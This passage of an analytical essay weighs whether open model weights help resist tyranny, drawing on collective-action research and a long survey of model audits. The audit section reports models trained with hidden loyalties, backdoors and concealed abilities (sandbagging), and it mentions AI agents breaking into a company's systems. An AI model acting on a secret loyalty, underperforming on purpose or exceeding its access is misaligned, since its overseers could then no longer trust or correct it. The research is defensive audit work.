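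Publishing weights makes it easier for outsiders to look for hidden loyalties, but a thorough search would also use the training data and code, which open-weight developers usually withhold. The models most likely to contain a dangerous hidden loyalty are the least likely to be public, because they would control weapons or do research inside a company.

Open weights remove one obstacle to the abuse of government power. Anthropic could object to certain uses of Claude because the Pentagon needed its cooperation. With an open-weight model, the Pentagon could run the model on its own machines and train away any refusals without anyone's permission. As open-weight models improve, a developer's objections will matter less to any government that can run them.

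### Remedies that need no release

Forethought proposes remedies that would keep dangerous weights private. One is to share access to the models more widely, so that no small group has abilities everyone else lacks. The range of people given access would depend on the ability. Strategic advice could usually be open to the public. Hacking tools would go first to the people who protect critical systems. Tools for designing weapons would stay restricted, but several branches of government would oversee their use. Employees, auditors and legislators from all the main parties could also have access to systems too dangerous to publish.

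Giving a thousand people access would add far fewer potential misusers than publishing the weights. If each person had a one-in-a-million chance of causing mass harm, the risk would be 0.1 per cent with a thousand people, compared with 63 per cent with a million. Developers could also monitor what the thousand did. But the June order shows how easily a government can withdraw shared access. It cut off foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, who might have been watching for abuse. An official who wanted exclusive access could give a similar order and cite national security. To prevent this, a law could require the government to get consent from a court or a legislative committee before cutting off the people responsible for oversight.

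Independent audits are the main defence against hidden loyalties. An auditor needs the weights, the training data and preferably the code and its change history, because an AI system might behave perfectly in every test and still have a secret aim. Once a model has passed, the developer can compute a digital fingerprint of its weights and store copies in several places. If the weights later change, their fingerprint will no longer match the stored copies. One honest auditor who finds a hidden loyalty can warn everybody. But the methods for finding one are still immature, and an auditor who relies on the developer's own AI could be using a tool with the same hidden loyalty. Several independent developers can help by using their systems to check each other's. Audits also don't protect against a system that openly obeys one leader.

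Governments need rules about their own use of AI to address that danger. Under Forethought's proposals, government systems would follow the law and would not serve a political party, and no one person would command enough armed robots to stage a coup. Large groups of robots would act only after several officials had approved the order, and a court might be able to veto it. If any three of five officials had to agree, this would be the 0.12 per cent case in the table, as long as the president could not pressure or replace them all. A more speculative rule would forbid fully autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens. Armies would also buy from several suppliers, though this would achieve little if all the suppliers used one company's AI to design their robots.

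Forethought particularly favors putting such rules into contracts between governments and AI companies, because a government cannot change a contract by itself. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that contracts offer less protection than this implies. A government can demand new terms and, if the company refuses, exclude it from government business and turn to a competitor. Under the appeals court's ruling, even restrictions that a developer has trained into a model can count against the developer. A law that applied the same limits to every supplier would be stronger, because the government could not turn to a more compliant competitor. But such a law would be harder to get than a contract, and it would work only if courts were willing to enforce it against the government.

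A determined leader could remove many of these safeguards but could not recall every copy of a published model. Forethought answers that many people would try to seize power only if they happened to get an easy chance. Safeguards that a more determined person could get past might still stop these opportunists. If safeguards lowered each controller's chance of attempting a takeover from 5 to 1 per cent, the risk from five controllers who could each succeed alone would fall from 23 to 4.9 per cent.

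## Whether resistance to tyranny must be collective, and what local AI changes

A ruler who gets past every legal safeguard still needs the public to put up with him. According to the asymmetry argument, people can bring down such a ruler only by acting together in large numbers, and private copies of an AI model would not help them do so. But even if resistance must be collective, private copies might make it easier for people to act together, as leaflets and telephones once did.

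### Why people who oppose a regime may not act

The economist Mancur Olson described the basic difficulty in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Everyone gains when a dictator falls, including those who stayed home, so each person is tempted to leave the danger to others. Suppose that a million people would each gain the equivalent of $10,000 from a free government, and that one more protester raises the chance of success by one in a million. That person's protest is worth $10,000 to the population as a whole but only one cent to the protester, which is less than the bus fare, so a purely selfish person would stay home even without the risk of prison.

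People also protest out of anger, duty or loyalty to friends, so Olson's reasoning does not mean that nobody will. But potential protesters may not know how many others feel as they do. The economist Timur Kuran argued that people who fear punishment pretend to support the regime, which he called preference falsification. Each sees the neighbours applauding and concludes that opposition is rare. The pretence also misleads the ruler. Kuran used it to explain why the revolutions in Iran in 1979 and Eastern Europe in 1989 surprised almost everybody.

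In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled how people decide whether to act based on how many others are acting. He gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will join in. Someone with a threshold of zero will act even if nobody else does, and someone with a threshold of 50 waits for 50 others. His main example was a riot, but he thought the model applied equally to strikes and voting.

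Imagine 100 people in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 now sees one rioter and joins, which brings in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. Now change the person with threshold 1 to a threshold of 2. The first person still breaks a window, but nobody else is willing to be second, and the riot ends with one participant. Small shifts in everyone's thresholds have equally large effects:

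| Thresholds in the crowd | People who join |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 … 99 | 100 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3 … 99 | 1 |
| The second crowd, with every threshold above zero lowered by one | 100 |
| The first crowd, with every threshold raised by one | 0 |

In general, let r(t) be the share of the crowd that has joined by time t, and F(x) the share whose threshold is x or less. Then

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)],

and the process stops when F(r) = r. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, state the condition for everyone in a group of N to join: for every whole number L from 0 to N − 1, more than L people must have a threshold of L or less. The second crowd fails at L = 1, because only one person in it has a threshold of 1 or less.

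The two crowds are almost identical, but a reporter would probably describe the first as a hundred radicals and the second as one troublemaker among law-abiding citizens. Quiet streets are therefore weak evidence that people support their government. Granovetter's example also shows why it is hard to predict the effect of a technology that slightly changes how difficult or risky it is to protest, since it might do nothing or might bring in the one missing participant.

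Real crowds are probably less fragile than this. In Macy and Evtushenko's model, people sometimes act before the number of participants reaches their threshold, or hold back after it does. In one version, a person whose threshold is one above the current number of participants acts 45 per cent of the time, and a person whose threshold is ten above it does so 12 per cent of the time. With these probabilities, about three people in the last crowd in the table would act at the start, where Granovetter's strict rule predicts none. Macy and Evtushenko found that a little randomness makes the outcome depend more on how much the group wants to act and less on a single missing person. They suggest this may help explain surprises such as the Arab Spring. But people are much less likely to act on impulse if they expect the police to shoot the first person who does.

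### Civil resistance and the 3.5 per cent rule

In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. About 53 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, and 26 per cent of the violent ones. This is likely in part because far more people will join a march or a strike than will take up arms, and because soldiers are more reluctant to shoot at unarmed crowds.

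Chenoweth later noticed that no government in the data had survived a campaign in which at least 3.5 per cent of the population took an active part at its peak. *The '3.5% rule'* (Robson, 2019) brought this figure to a wide audience, and activists began to use it as a target. In the United States it would mean about 12 million people. Chenoweth's team estimates that between 2 and 4.8 million people, or 0.6 to 1.4 per cent of the population, joined the "No Kings" demonstrations against President Trump on 14 June 2025 (Harvard Kennedy School, 2025).

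Chenoweth's *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (2020) presents the figure as a description of past movements, not a law, and gives a counterexample. The uprising in Bahrain that began in 2011 failed even though more than 6 per cent of the population took part at its peak. Most successful nonviolent mass movements never reached 3.5 per cent. Chenoweth also thinks that organisation, momentum and good leadership probably matter as much as size and often precede it. A large crowd may therefore be partly a sign that a movement is already strong, in which case filling a square by some other means would achieve less. Commons Library, a collection of resources for activists, quotes Chenoweth as saying that the people in the streets are usually "the tip of the iceberg" of a movement's support.

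Others doubt the data themselves. *The 3.5% fallacy* (Politics Outdoors, 2025) points out that Chenoweth and Stephan had to compare reports on very different movements, written in different languages and for different media. Alexei Anisin, whose criticism is summarised in the encyclopaedia article *3.5% rule*, believes that the data set leaves out some failed nonviolent uprisings and some successful violent ones, and that it ignores the sticks, stones and burning cars that helped some supposedly nonviolent revolutions succeed. Chenoweth and colleagues have since widened and corrected the data. If failed nonviolent movements are still missing, the true success rate of nonviolent resistance is lower than 53 per cent.

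None of these criticisms implies that a handful of people is enough. In a country of 50 million, a campaign that reaches only 1 per cent still involves half a million people. The number needed varies greatly from case to case, but in all these cases it is far above one. There is also little reason to expect a few armed rebels to do better. Only 8 per cent of violent revolutions since 2010 have succeeded, according to Chenoweth's figures in Peace Magazine's *Newsworthy*.

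Nonviolent campaigns have become less successful too, with fewer than 34 per cent succeeding since 2010. Chenoweth's *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) attributes the decline to cleverer governments and to changes in the movements. By Chenoweth's count, average peak participation fell from 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 per cent after 2010. Movements also came to rely heavily on street demonstrations, which people can improvise at short notice. Meanwhile, governments learned to keep elites loyal and to infiltrate and divide their opponents, according to a Waging Nonviolence (2017) report on Chenoweth's research. Governments also became better at keeping their security forces from changing sides.

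This decline coincided with the spread of smartphones and social media, which made it easier to call a demonstration. That is a reason not to assume that a movement becomes more likely to win whenever organising gets easier. It does not prove that the technology weakened resistance, because so much else changed in those years.

### When a larger protest keeps people at home

Granovetter assumed that people become more willing to protest as others join. Olson's reasoning suggests the opposite, since someone who expects a huge crowd may feel unneeded. Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Protests as Strategic Games*, tested these predictions on 1,234 students in Hong Kong before the annual pro-democracy march of 1 July 2016.

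A week before the march, the students said whether they planned to attend and guessed what share of the others did. The day before the march, the researchers told a random two-thirds of the students the true figure, 17 per cent. This raised expectations of turnout among those who had guessed too low and lowered them among those who had guessed too high. Two weeks after the march, the researchers asked who had gone.

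Students who learned that more people planned to march than they had guessed were less likely to march themselves, and those who learned that fewer people planned to were more likely to. Among students who had guessed too low, 1.4 per cent of the informed marched, compared with 3.5 per cent of the uninformed. Among those who had guessed too high, 7.3 per cent of the informed marched, compared with 0.9 per cent of the uninformed. The second difference is strong evidence, though it rests on small numbers (18 of 248 informed students and one of 113 uninformed ones). The first is weaker, because it was significant only at the 10 per cent level.

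Cantoni and colleagues offer three tentative explanations. Some students may have wanted the march to reach a certain size and stayed away once they thought it would. The students also believed the government was more likely to crack down on a larger protest. And someone who wants to show commitment shows more of it by joining a small march than a big one.

The result may not apply to a revolution. The march took place every year, and in 2016 the Hong Kong government still protected freedom of assembly, so a student who missed one could go to the next. Cantoni and colleagues expect Granovetter's pattern to be more common in a single confrontation that ends in either the dictator's fall or the movement's defeat. Their experiment still shows that telling people how many others are on their side, the seemingly obvious cure for Kuran's problem, can reduce turnout.

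### What phones and social networks changed

Mobile phones and social networks affected protest much more than a new reference book would have, and researchers have measured some of these effects. Measuring them is difficult mainly because these technologies arrive first in large cities, where protests are also more common. In a simple comparison, phones would therefore appear to cause protests that would have happened anyway.

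Manacorda and Tesei (2020), in *Liberation Technology*, addressed this by using differences in how often lightning strikes. Storms damage phone equipment, so African areas with a lot of lightning got coverage more slowly, for reasons unrelated to politics. The economists compared small areas across the whole continent from 1998 to 2012. When economic growth fell by about four percentage points, protests per person rose by 8 to 23 per cent more in areas with full coverage than in areas with none. In good times, phones made no difference to protests. They also checked that lightning did not predict protests before phones arrived.

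*Liberation Technology*, the researchers' own summary in Microeconomic Insights, attributes the effect of mobile phones on protest about equally to two causes. People with phones learned more about the state of the economy, and they responded more to whether their neighbours were protesting. The effect was larger in undemocratic countries and where the state controlled the traditional media. But the phones studied were simple ones for calls and text messages, and the results may not hold for smartphones, which also give governments more ways to watch and persuade people.

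*Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) found that coordination mattered more than information in the Russian protests that followed the fraudulent parliamentary election of December 2011. Pavel Durov launched the social network VK in 2006, just after leaving St Petersburg State University. Its first users were mostly his fellow students, who then brought in friends and relatives at home. Cities that happened to send many students to the university in Durov's years therefore had more VK users in 2011 than cities that sent them a few years earlier or later. The study used this chance difference to estimate VK's effect on the protests. On the first weekend, people protested in 133 of the 625 cities studied. Ten per cent more VK users in a city raised the chance of a protest by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19 per cent.

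VK seems to have done this by helping people who were already angry to find each other. Activists in almost every city that had a protest set up a VK group where people exchanged practical details. VK's effect on protests was stronger in large cities, where coordination is harder, and appeared only where VK had enough users. Protests were smaller where people were divided between VK and Facebook, although both networks carried plenty of news about the fraud. VK did not turn people against the government. The governing party and its candidates won more votes where VK was more popular, and posts on the network were on average neutral or favourable to the government.

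Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2023), in *Social media and protest participation*, report that these results held after errors in two control variables were corrected. They also warn that the protests surprised the Russian government, which had no time to prepare, and that a government expecting such effects can censor or manipulate a social network. The protests did not bring down the government, and Vladimir Putin won the presidential election three months later.

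In the early 2010s, Chinese censors concentrated on preventing coordination. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism But Silences Collective Expression*, collected millions of posts from nearly 1,400 social media services before the censors could remove them, and checked later which ones had disappeared. According to a summary by Lantern, which makes software for getting around censorship, censors removed about 80 per cent of posts about events that might bring people together, whether the posts supported the state or criticised it, but only about 10 per cent of posts on other topics. For example, after the artist Ai Weiwei was arrested in April 2011, the number of posts about him and the rate of censorship rose sharply, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media*.

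*Dilemma of Criticism*, a later study of Chinese media, accepts the strong evidence for this pattern but argues that the pattern can't explain every decision to censor. The posts are also well over a decade old. Still, these officials had strong reason to learn what threatened them, and they worried much less about one angry citizen than about several who might meet.

### What a private model makes easier

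None of these studies tested language models, and a model on a laptop, unlike a phone or a social network, does not connect its owner to anybody. VK became more useful to each protester as more people joined it, so the evidence on VK is a poor reason to expect open weights to produce protests. The African study is slightly more encouraging, because about half of the effect there came from better information, and a model can supply information.

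The burdens of resistance are roughly work and danger, and a private model mainly reduces the work. It can translate a leaflet into a minority language, draft a press release, summarise a large set of leaked documents, or explain what a law on public meetings forbids. It can also help an organiser plan food and transport for a strike. A small group could do in an evening the work that used to take a large group a week. Legal help is the weakest of these uses, because a model may describe a rule that doesn't exist or is out of date, and it can't represent anyone in court.

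A closed model does most of these things at least as well, so the benefit of open weights is only what they add beyond that. For an activist who runs a model on their own laptop, the main addition is that no provider can hand their requests to the police or withdraw the model. The police can still seize the laptop, so a private copy protects people from mass monitoring more than from a search of their home.

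A private copy also keeps working when the government shuts down the internet, if somebody has downloaded it beforehand and has electricity. A small model such as Gemma 4 31B is the realistic choice, since an activist can't hide the servers that Kimi K3 needs. An offline model has no information about events after its training. People can use it to learn how to treat an injury, but not to find out where the police are today or to send a message to the next town. They need some other means of communication for that, which a shutdown is meant to take away.

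These uses do not require many people to have a copy. One volunteer with a laptop can translate leaflets for an entire movement. The asymmetry argument therefore goes too far if it relies on the idea that resistance needs many copies because it needs many people. A million protesters might need only a few hundred copies. Opponents of release could reply that a vetting scheme could supply that many without the risks of publication. But an oppressive government would not approve these activists, and a foreign developer would find it hard to check who they are.

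### What it barely changes

The danger of resisting is much harder to reduce than the work. Suppose that for a typical organiser, work makes up 10 per cent of the burden of resisting, and the risk of losing a job, going to prison or being shot makes up the rest. A model that halves the work then reduces the burden by only 5 per cent. Someone who only attends a march has hardly any work to save.

Trust is a similar problem. Before people plan anything illegal together, they need to know that none of them is an informer. They usually learn this by knowing each other for years, and no model can establish that a stranger is trustworthy. AI could even make it harder to trust people online, because a friendly new member of the group may be a bot run by the police.

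Private models do not solve Olson's problem, because one person's chance of changing the outcome is as small as before. They do not solve Kuran's problem either, because the secrecy that protects a dissident who confides in a model on a laptop also leaves neighbours who oppose the regime believing that they are alone. People in Russia who announced on VK that they were going to protest took a risk that private users of a model avoid, and their announcements were useful to others partly because of that risk.

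Granovetter's example is the best reason to think that making resistance slightly easier could still matter. The second crowd failed because of one person, and lowering that person's threshold from 2 to 1 would have brought all 100 into the street. Organisers do most of the work of resistance and tend to have low thresholds, so a tool that helped only them might supply the second or third participant everyone else was waiting for. But the fourth crowd failed because joining became slightly harder for everyone. AI surveillance could have the same effect, and could make an uprising less likely even if activists had excellent models of their own.

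To measure the effect of local AI, researchers would need a natural experiment like the ones in Africa and Russia, one that gave some towns more private models than others for reasons unrelated to politics. Counting the activists who use such models would not be enough, because most of them would have protested anyway.

### Strikes and defections after automation

If AI replaces the workers, soldiers and officials that rulers have depended on, the past success rates of protest may be a poor guide to whether future protests will succeed, however many citizens take part.

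The force of a strike would depend on which jobs people still did, as well as how many. If AI did 90 per cent of a country's work and every task were independent, a strike by all the remaining workers would reduce output by at most 10 per cent. But many tasks depend on each other. If machines ran the power stations and the grid, but 200 human engineers did repairs that no machine could do, a strike by those engineers would eventually cut off everyone's electricity. Production would then follow Hirshleifer's minimum rule, and the least automated step would determine how much the strikers could stop.

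Automation could therefore leave fewer people with the power to strike before it removed that power altogether. Two hundred engineers can organise more easily than two million factory workers, but they are also easier to watch, and a government could afford to pay each of them ten times the normal salary. Everyone else would depend on a small, well-paid group being willing to take risks for them.

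Replacing some soldiers with machines could stop defections sooner, because soldiers watch each other just as protesters do. Suppose 100 soldiers have orders to fire on a crowd, and their thresholds for refusing run from 0 to 99, so the first refuses unprompted, the second after one refusal, and so on. If all of them are human, each refusal leads to the next until nobody obeys. If the government replaces one soldier, chosen at random, with a machine that always obeys, the refusals stop on average after about 50 soldiers, because the soldier who would have refused next is missing. With ten machines, they stop on average after about eight.

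As with the riot, this strict version exaggerates the effect, since some soldiers would refuse without waiting for an exact number of others to join them. But it suggests that a ruler could make a mutiny much less likely without automating most of an army. The remaining soldiers would also know that the machines would carry out the order anyway, so they would risk just as much by refusing and save fewer lives.

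The machines might refuse too, if their developers had trained them to reject illegal orders. Machines running the same model would probably all obey or all refuse, so the outcome would depend much more on how a few people had trained the model than on how many citizens protested.

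## Whether one capable defender is enough

If a few people decide whether a government's machines will obey illegal orders, one person who discovers their decision could warn the whole country. Such cases count against the premise that protection from tyranny always needs many people. When one person's success protects everyone, one defender with an open-weight model might do as much good as a malicious user could do harm. But a warning doesn't restrain a ruler until somebody acts on it, so whether one defender is enough largely depends on how much others must still do.

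### Tasks that need one success

In March 2024 Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logging in to a computer took about half a second longer than it should. He traced the delay to a backdoor in xz, a compression program used by many Linux systems. Somebody had planted it after spending more than two years winning the maintainer's trust. Freund published his finding, and developers withdrew the altered version before most systems had installed it. Although nobody had appointed him to do so, Freund provided best-shot protection, in which the most successful defender protects everybody.

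One team can also write a tool for getting around censorship, but keeping it running takes more people. Tor, a network that hides which websites its users visit, sends their traffic through several thousand computers that volunteers provide. When a government blocks the computers it knows about, other volunteers have to supply new ones.

Other tasks need many people from the start. In March 1920 a general strike by millions of German workers and civil servants' refusal to cooperate ended a military coup in Berlin within days. A few politicians and union leaders called the strike, but it would have failed if workers had ignored the call. Blocking an order usually takes many refusals too, although an institution's rules can change the number. One officer can stop a missile launch that requires two officers to turn their keys, but both must refuse if either can launch the missile alone.

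| Task | Who must succeed first | What others must then do |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing a flaw in software | One team | Install the fix |
| Building a tool to get around censorship | One team | Run the servers and pass the tool on |
| Exposing a surveillance system | One investigator or insider | Believe the evidence and make the government stop |
| Finding a hidden loyalty in a model | One auditor | Confirm it and stop using the model |
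| General strike or mass refusal of orders | Many workers, soldiers or officials | Hold out until the ruler gives way |
| Defeating the ruler by force | One state or laboratory of similar power | Little, if it is strong enough |

One capable defender is enough for software fixes, which protect people without anyone having to confront the ruler. For surveillance systems and hidden loyalties, one defender is only partly enough. One person can discover them, but a surveillance system keeps running until somebody switches it off.

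Suppose n teams each have a chance q of discovering a hidden loyalty in a ruler's AI system. If at least one team succeeds, courts, officials or the public stop the system with probability a. The chance of stopping it is

[1 − (1 − q)ⁿ] × a.

If q is 5 per cent and a is 20 per cent, ten teams give an 8 per cent chance of stopping the system and a hundred teams give almost 20 per cent. Even a million teams could not raise the chance above 20 per cent. The number of defenders therefore matters, even though one success is enough, until the chance nears that limit. After that, only institutions more willing to act would help.

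### What the Pegasus investigation changed

Pegasus, a program that the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments, can read the messages on a phone and switch on its microphone without the owner noticing. In July 2021 the journalism organisation Forbidden Stories, Amnesty International and 17 news organisations published an investigation based on a leaked list of more than 50,000 phone numbers. They believed NSO's customers had selected the numbers as possible targets, which NSO denied. Amnesty examined 67 of the phones and found traces of Pegasus, or of attempts to install it, on 37.

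That September, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found one of the flaws that Pegasus exploited on a Saudi activist's phone. It told Apple, which released a fix within a week. The fix protected everyone who installed it from that attack, even people who had never heard of NSO. But it depended on Apple, which the governments using Pegasus did not control, and it did not end the spying. In 2023 Citizen Lab found Pegasus getting into iPhones through new flaws.

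The political results varied much more. The United States restricted American exports to NSO in November 2021. In Hungary, where the targets included journalists, a senior ruling-party politician admitted that the government had bought Pegasus. Prosecutors found no unlawful surveillance, and Viktor Orbán's party won the next election with a two-thirds majority. In Poland, the prosecutor general reported in 2024 that the authorities had used Pegasus against almost 600 people, but by then voters had removed the government responsible.

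Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance in 2013 had more effect on the law, because courts and legislators could act on them. In 2015 an appeals court ruled that the government's mass collection of phone records was illegal, and Congress ended it in that form a month later. But intelligence agencies continued to collect foreigners' messages from American internet companies, and Congress renewed their power to do so in 2018 and 2024.

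A private AI model could have helped these investigators read the leaked material faster, but it could not have supplied the material. Snowden had the documents because of his job, and Citizen Lab had the activist's phone.

### What auditors can find in a model

Anyone who has a model's weights can look for hidden behaviour without help from an insider. To test how well this works, researchers train models to have a harmless imitation of a hidden loyalty or backdoor (a behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger), then see whether an auditor who has not been told what they planted can find it.

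*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) reports the most encouraging result. The study used 33 models that researchers had trained for narrow purposes, such as giving risky financial advice or stating false facts about baking. AI agents tried to identify each model's purpose by questioning it and the version from before that training. Some agents also received a comparison of the two versions' activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer. With the comparison and five questions, the agent identified the broad purpose of 91 per cent of the models. Without it, the best agent identified 39 per cent, even with 50 questions. But broader training, the kind that turns a raw model into a chatbot, left few traces or none, so the method may work much less well on an ordinary commercial model.

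In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found that access to a model's internals helped much less. They built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator had ten guesses at each behaviour. It succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time through ordinary conversation and 58 per cent with the best tool, which had a second model write many different texts for the suspect model to continue and did not use internal activations. Tools that read or changed activations helped with some models but did worse than the best tools that did neither. On the hardest group of models to audit, the average success rate was only 22 per cent.

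These results weaken the case for having the weights less than they seem to. Many closed services allow only conversation, whereas someone with the weights can give the model any text to continue. The success rates also overstate what an auditor could show, since a list of ten possible loyalties, one of them correct, is not yet a credible accusation.

False alarms were a serious problem in Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a test by researchers from AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to hide some of their abilities during tests. The other team had the models themselves and 160 hours to work, but classified only one of the five correctly. It missed one of the two altered models and flagged all three unaltered ones. After another 80 hours, in which it could also train the models, it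 got two right. Training on a single correct answer always brought out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved unaltered models too. These figures are very rough because they come from one team and five models.

Searches for backdoors have gone better. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a clean public model to imitate a suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary requests. These requests almost never contain the trigger, so the imitating model does not learn the hidden behaviour, and the two models differ most on requests close to the trigger. The researchers ranked 518 groups of requests by how much the models differed. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the method scored between 0.40 and 0.91 for eight models with backdoors, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. It also picked out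 politically censored topics in Qwen2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, better than chance. However, the researchers deliberately included a few groups of requests related to the triggers, and an auditor would have to hope a general collection contained some.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that can detect a backdoor even when its user doesn't know the trigger. Microsoft tested it on models with up to 14 billion parameters and reports few false alarms, but gives no success rate. The scanner needs the model's files, and it works best when the trigger always produces the same response.

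A hidden loyalty could be harder to find than such a backdoor. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* distinguishes loyalties that need a specific trigger from those in which the model continually judges when and how to help its master. A model of the second kind might have no fixed trigger or response for a scanner to look for. Kwon and colleagues write in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* that researchers can already train open-weight models to have secret loyalties that auditors miss if they can only question the model.

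### Convincing other people

An auditor who reports a hidden loyalty in a model still has to persuade others that it is real. Suppose that one model in a hundred has a hidden loyalty, and that an audit flags 90 per cent of those models but also 5 per cent of the rest. Out of 10,000 models, it would flag 90 correctly and 495 wrongly, so only 15 per cent of the flagged models would have a hidden loyalty. If a second, equally accurate audit with independent errors flagged the same model, the chance that the model had one would rise to 77 per cent. Discovery may therefore take two or three auditors instead of one, which is still far fewer people than a protest needs. They would have to use different methods, because auditors who share a faulty tool will make the same mistakes.

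Published weights make it easier to confirm a finding. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reported that DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, was more likely to write insecure code when a request mentioned topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, for example by saying that Uyghurs ran the organisation that needed the code. Without such details, 19 per cent of the model's answers contained flaws, close to the 16 per cent for a Western open model, according to the national security publication Lawfare. CrowdStrike stressed, in comments published by SecurityBrief UK, that the effect is an average over many answers, so a single answer proves nothing. But anyone with the hardware can repeat the test on the same files, which DeepSeek cannot change. The test does not show whether DeepSeek intended the effect.

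Outsiders can sometimes detect bias in a closed model without access to its weights. Kwon and colleagues mention a widely available model that regularly consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. They may mean xAI's Grok 4. In July 2025, users noticed it searching for the opinions of Elon Musk, who owns the company, and xAI changed the model's instructions within days. Users could notice this because the service showed them the searches. A preference stored in the weights would have been much harder for them to detect.

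### When the ruler's model is closed

A ruler who planned to misuse an AI system would probably not publish it. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) notes that a regulator called in after an incident typically sees only the system's inputs and outputs. To see more, the regulator needs the cooperation of whoever holds the model.

That is a serious handicap if the holder is dishonest. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated audits that varied in access to a model's internals, number of queries and computing power. Extra queries and computing power were more useful than access for estimating whether a model treated two groups differently. But access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had passed off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another. An auditor of a tyrant's system would have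 to worry about this kind of deception. The simulations used small classifiers, though, so the result may not hold for large language models.

Open weights can still help indirectly. All these experiments used open-weight language models, so publishing weights gives auditors models to practise on. The largest had 72 billion parameters, about a fortieth as many as Kimi K3, so opponents of release can reply that small models are enough for practice. Open weights would help more directly if a government built its system by retraining a published model and an insider leaked the altered version. Outsiders could then compare it with the original, as Minder, Dumas and colleagues did.

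The defender would also have a weaker model and less computing power. The experiments provide little evidence about this, because the auditors often had the better model. In *AuditBench*, for example, the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, while most of the suspect models were versions of the older and weaker Llama 3.3. Forethought expects secret loyalties to be especially hard to detect when a project is technologically far ahead of its overseers. It also estimates that by 2030 an AI company could probably run millions of copies of an advanced system, if each was as efficient as a human brain.

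How much this inequality matters depends on the task. Freund did not need more computing power than his opponent, because he had the altered program and had noticed one suspicious delay. A defender with a small server could examine a leaked file or find a flaw in a phone, but could not keep up with millions of AI systems inventing new attacks every day.

### Giving access only to vetted defenders

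Opponents of release can agree that one good auditor is enough and still want to keep the weights private. Developers could let a few dozen trusted auditors inspect the closed models that matter most. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three levels of access, from questioning the model with minimal background information to examining its internals with comprehensive information about it. If deeper access raised each team's chance of finding a hidden loyalty from 5 to 20 per cent, there would be an 89 per cent chance that at least one of ten vetted teams would find it. With a 5 per cent chance each, it would take about 44 teams to match that.

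This is a good reply if whoever grants access is honest, but at present that is mostly the companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outsiders' access to the most advanced models is at the developer's discretion, and that access to internals is very limited. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to investigate seven questions agreed in advance, according to Goyal and colleagues. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. An executive who had hidden a loyalty in a model could use similar conditions to keep auditors away from that model.

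A law could take the decision away from companies, but a government that did the vetting could choose auditors loyal to itself. It would be safer if several independent bodies, such as a court, the opposition parties and a foreign institute, each chose some of the auditors. If three such bodies each had an independent 10 per cent chance of being under the ruler's control, the chance that the ruler controlled all three would be 0.1 per cent.

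Even then, the government could cut the auditors off with an order like the one it gave Anthropic in June 2026. Auditors with copies on their own machines would be harder to stop, but each copy would be another chance for the weights to leak. Vetting also excludes people nobody thought to invite. Freund found a backdoor without looking for one, and no authority would have known to vet him beforehand.

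### A rival strong enough to win alone

A state or laboratory as powerful as the tyrant could act without convincing the public or a court. Publishing weights does not create such a rival, because the people who have them would still lack the computing power, factories and soldiers. Rivals also act for their own reasons, and most tyrants who leave their neighbours alone are not invaded. Vietnam invaded Cambodia in December 1978 and took the capital within two weeks. Khmer Rouge rule had killed well over a million Cambodians, but Vietnam invaded mainly because the Khmer Rouge had been attacking Vietnamese villages.

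Vietnam then set up a government of its choice and kept troops in Cambodia for about ten years. An AI laboratory that could defeat a government's robots by itself would likewise be strong enough to replace that government. Someone who publishes a software fix gains no comparable power over the people who install it.

Foreign rivals may also lose the ability to intervene. Forethought warns that very rapid progress in AI could give one country such a lead that the leaders of a coup there could control the rest of the world. Other states would then have to act before the lead became too large, perhaps before the coup had happened. An auditor's evidence could help them even if the country's own courts ignored it, but a mistake by the auditor might lead them to start a war over a coup that nobody was planning.

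## What authoritarian states gain from open weights

A dictator's police can download a published model as easily as his opponents can. If release strengthens the police more than the opposition, open weights offer no protection against tyranny to weigh against the risk of mass harm. Examples of police using such models are not enough to show that release strengthened them, because they might have had equally good AI without it.

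### Documented uses

Most of the public evidence concerns China, and it ranges from a laboratory prototype to systems that officials say they already use.

| Model | User | Evidence | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | Chinese military researchers | Their research paper | Prototype |
| DeepSeek models | Chinese police, prisons and a city government | Their own announcements | Claimed deployment |
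| Llama 3.1 8B | Operators probably based in China | Code they pasted into ChatGPT | Development, use unconfirmed |
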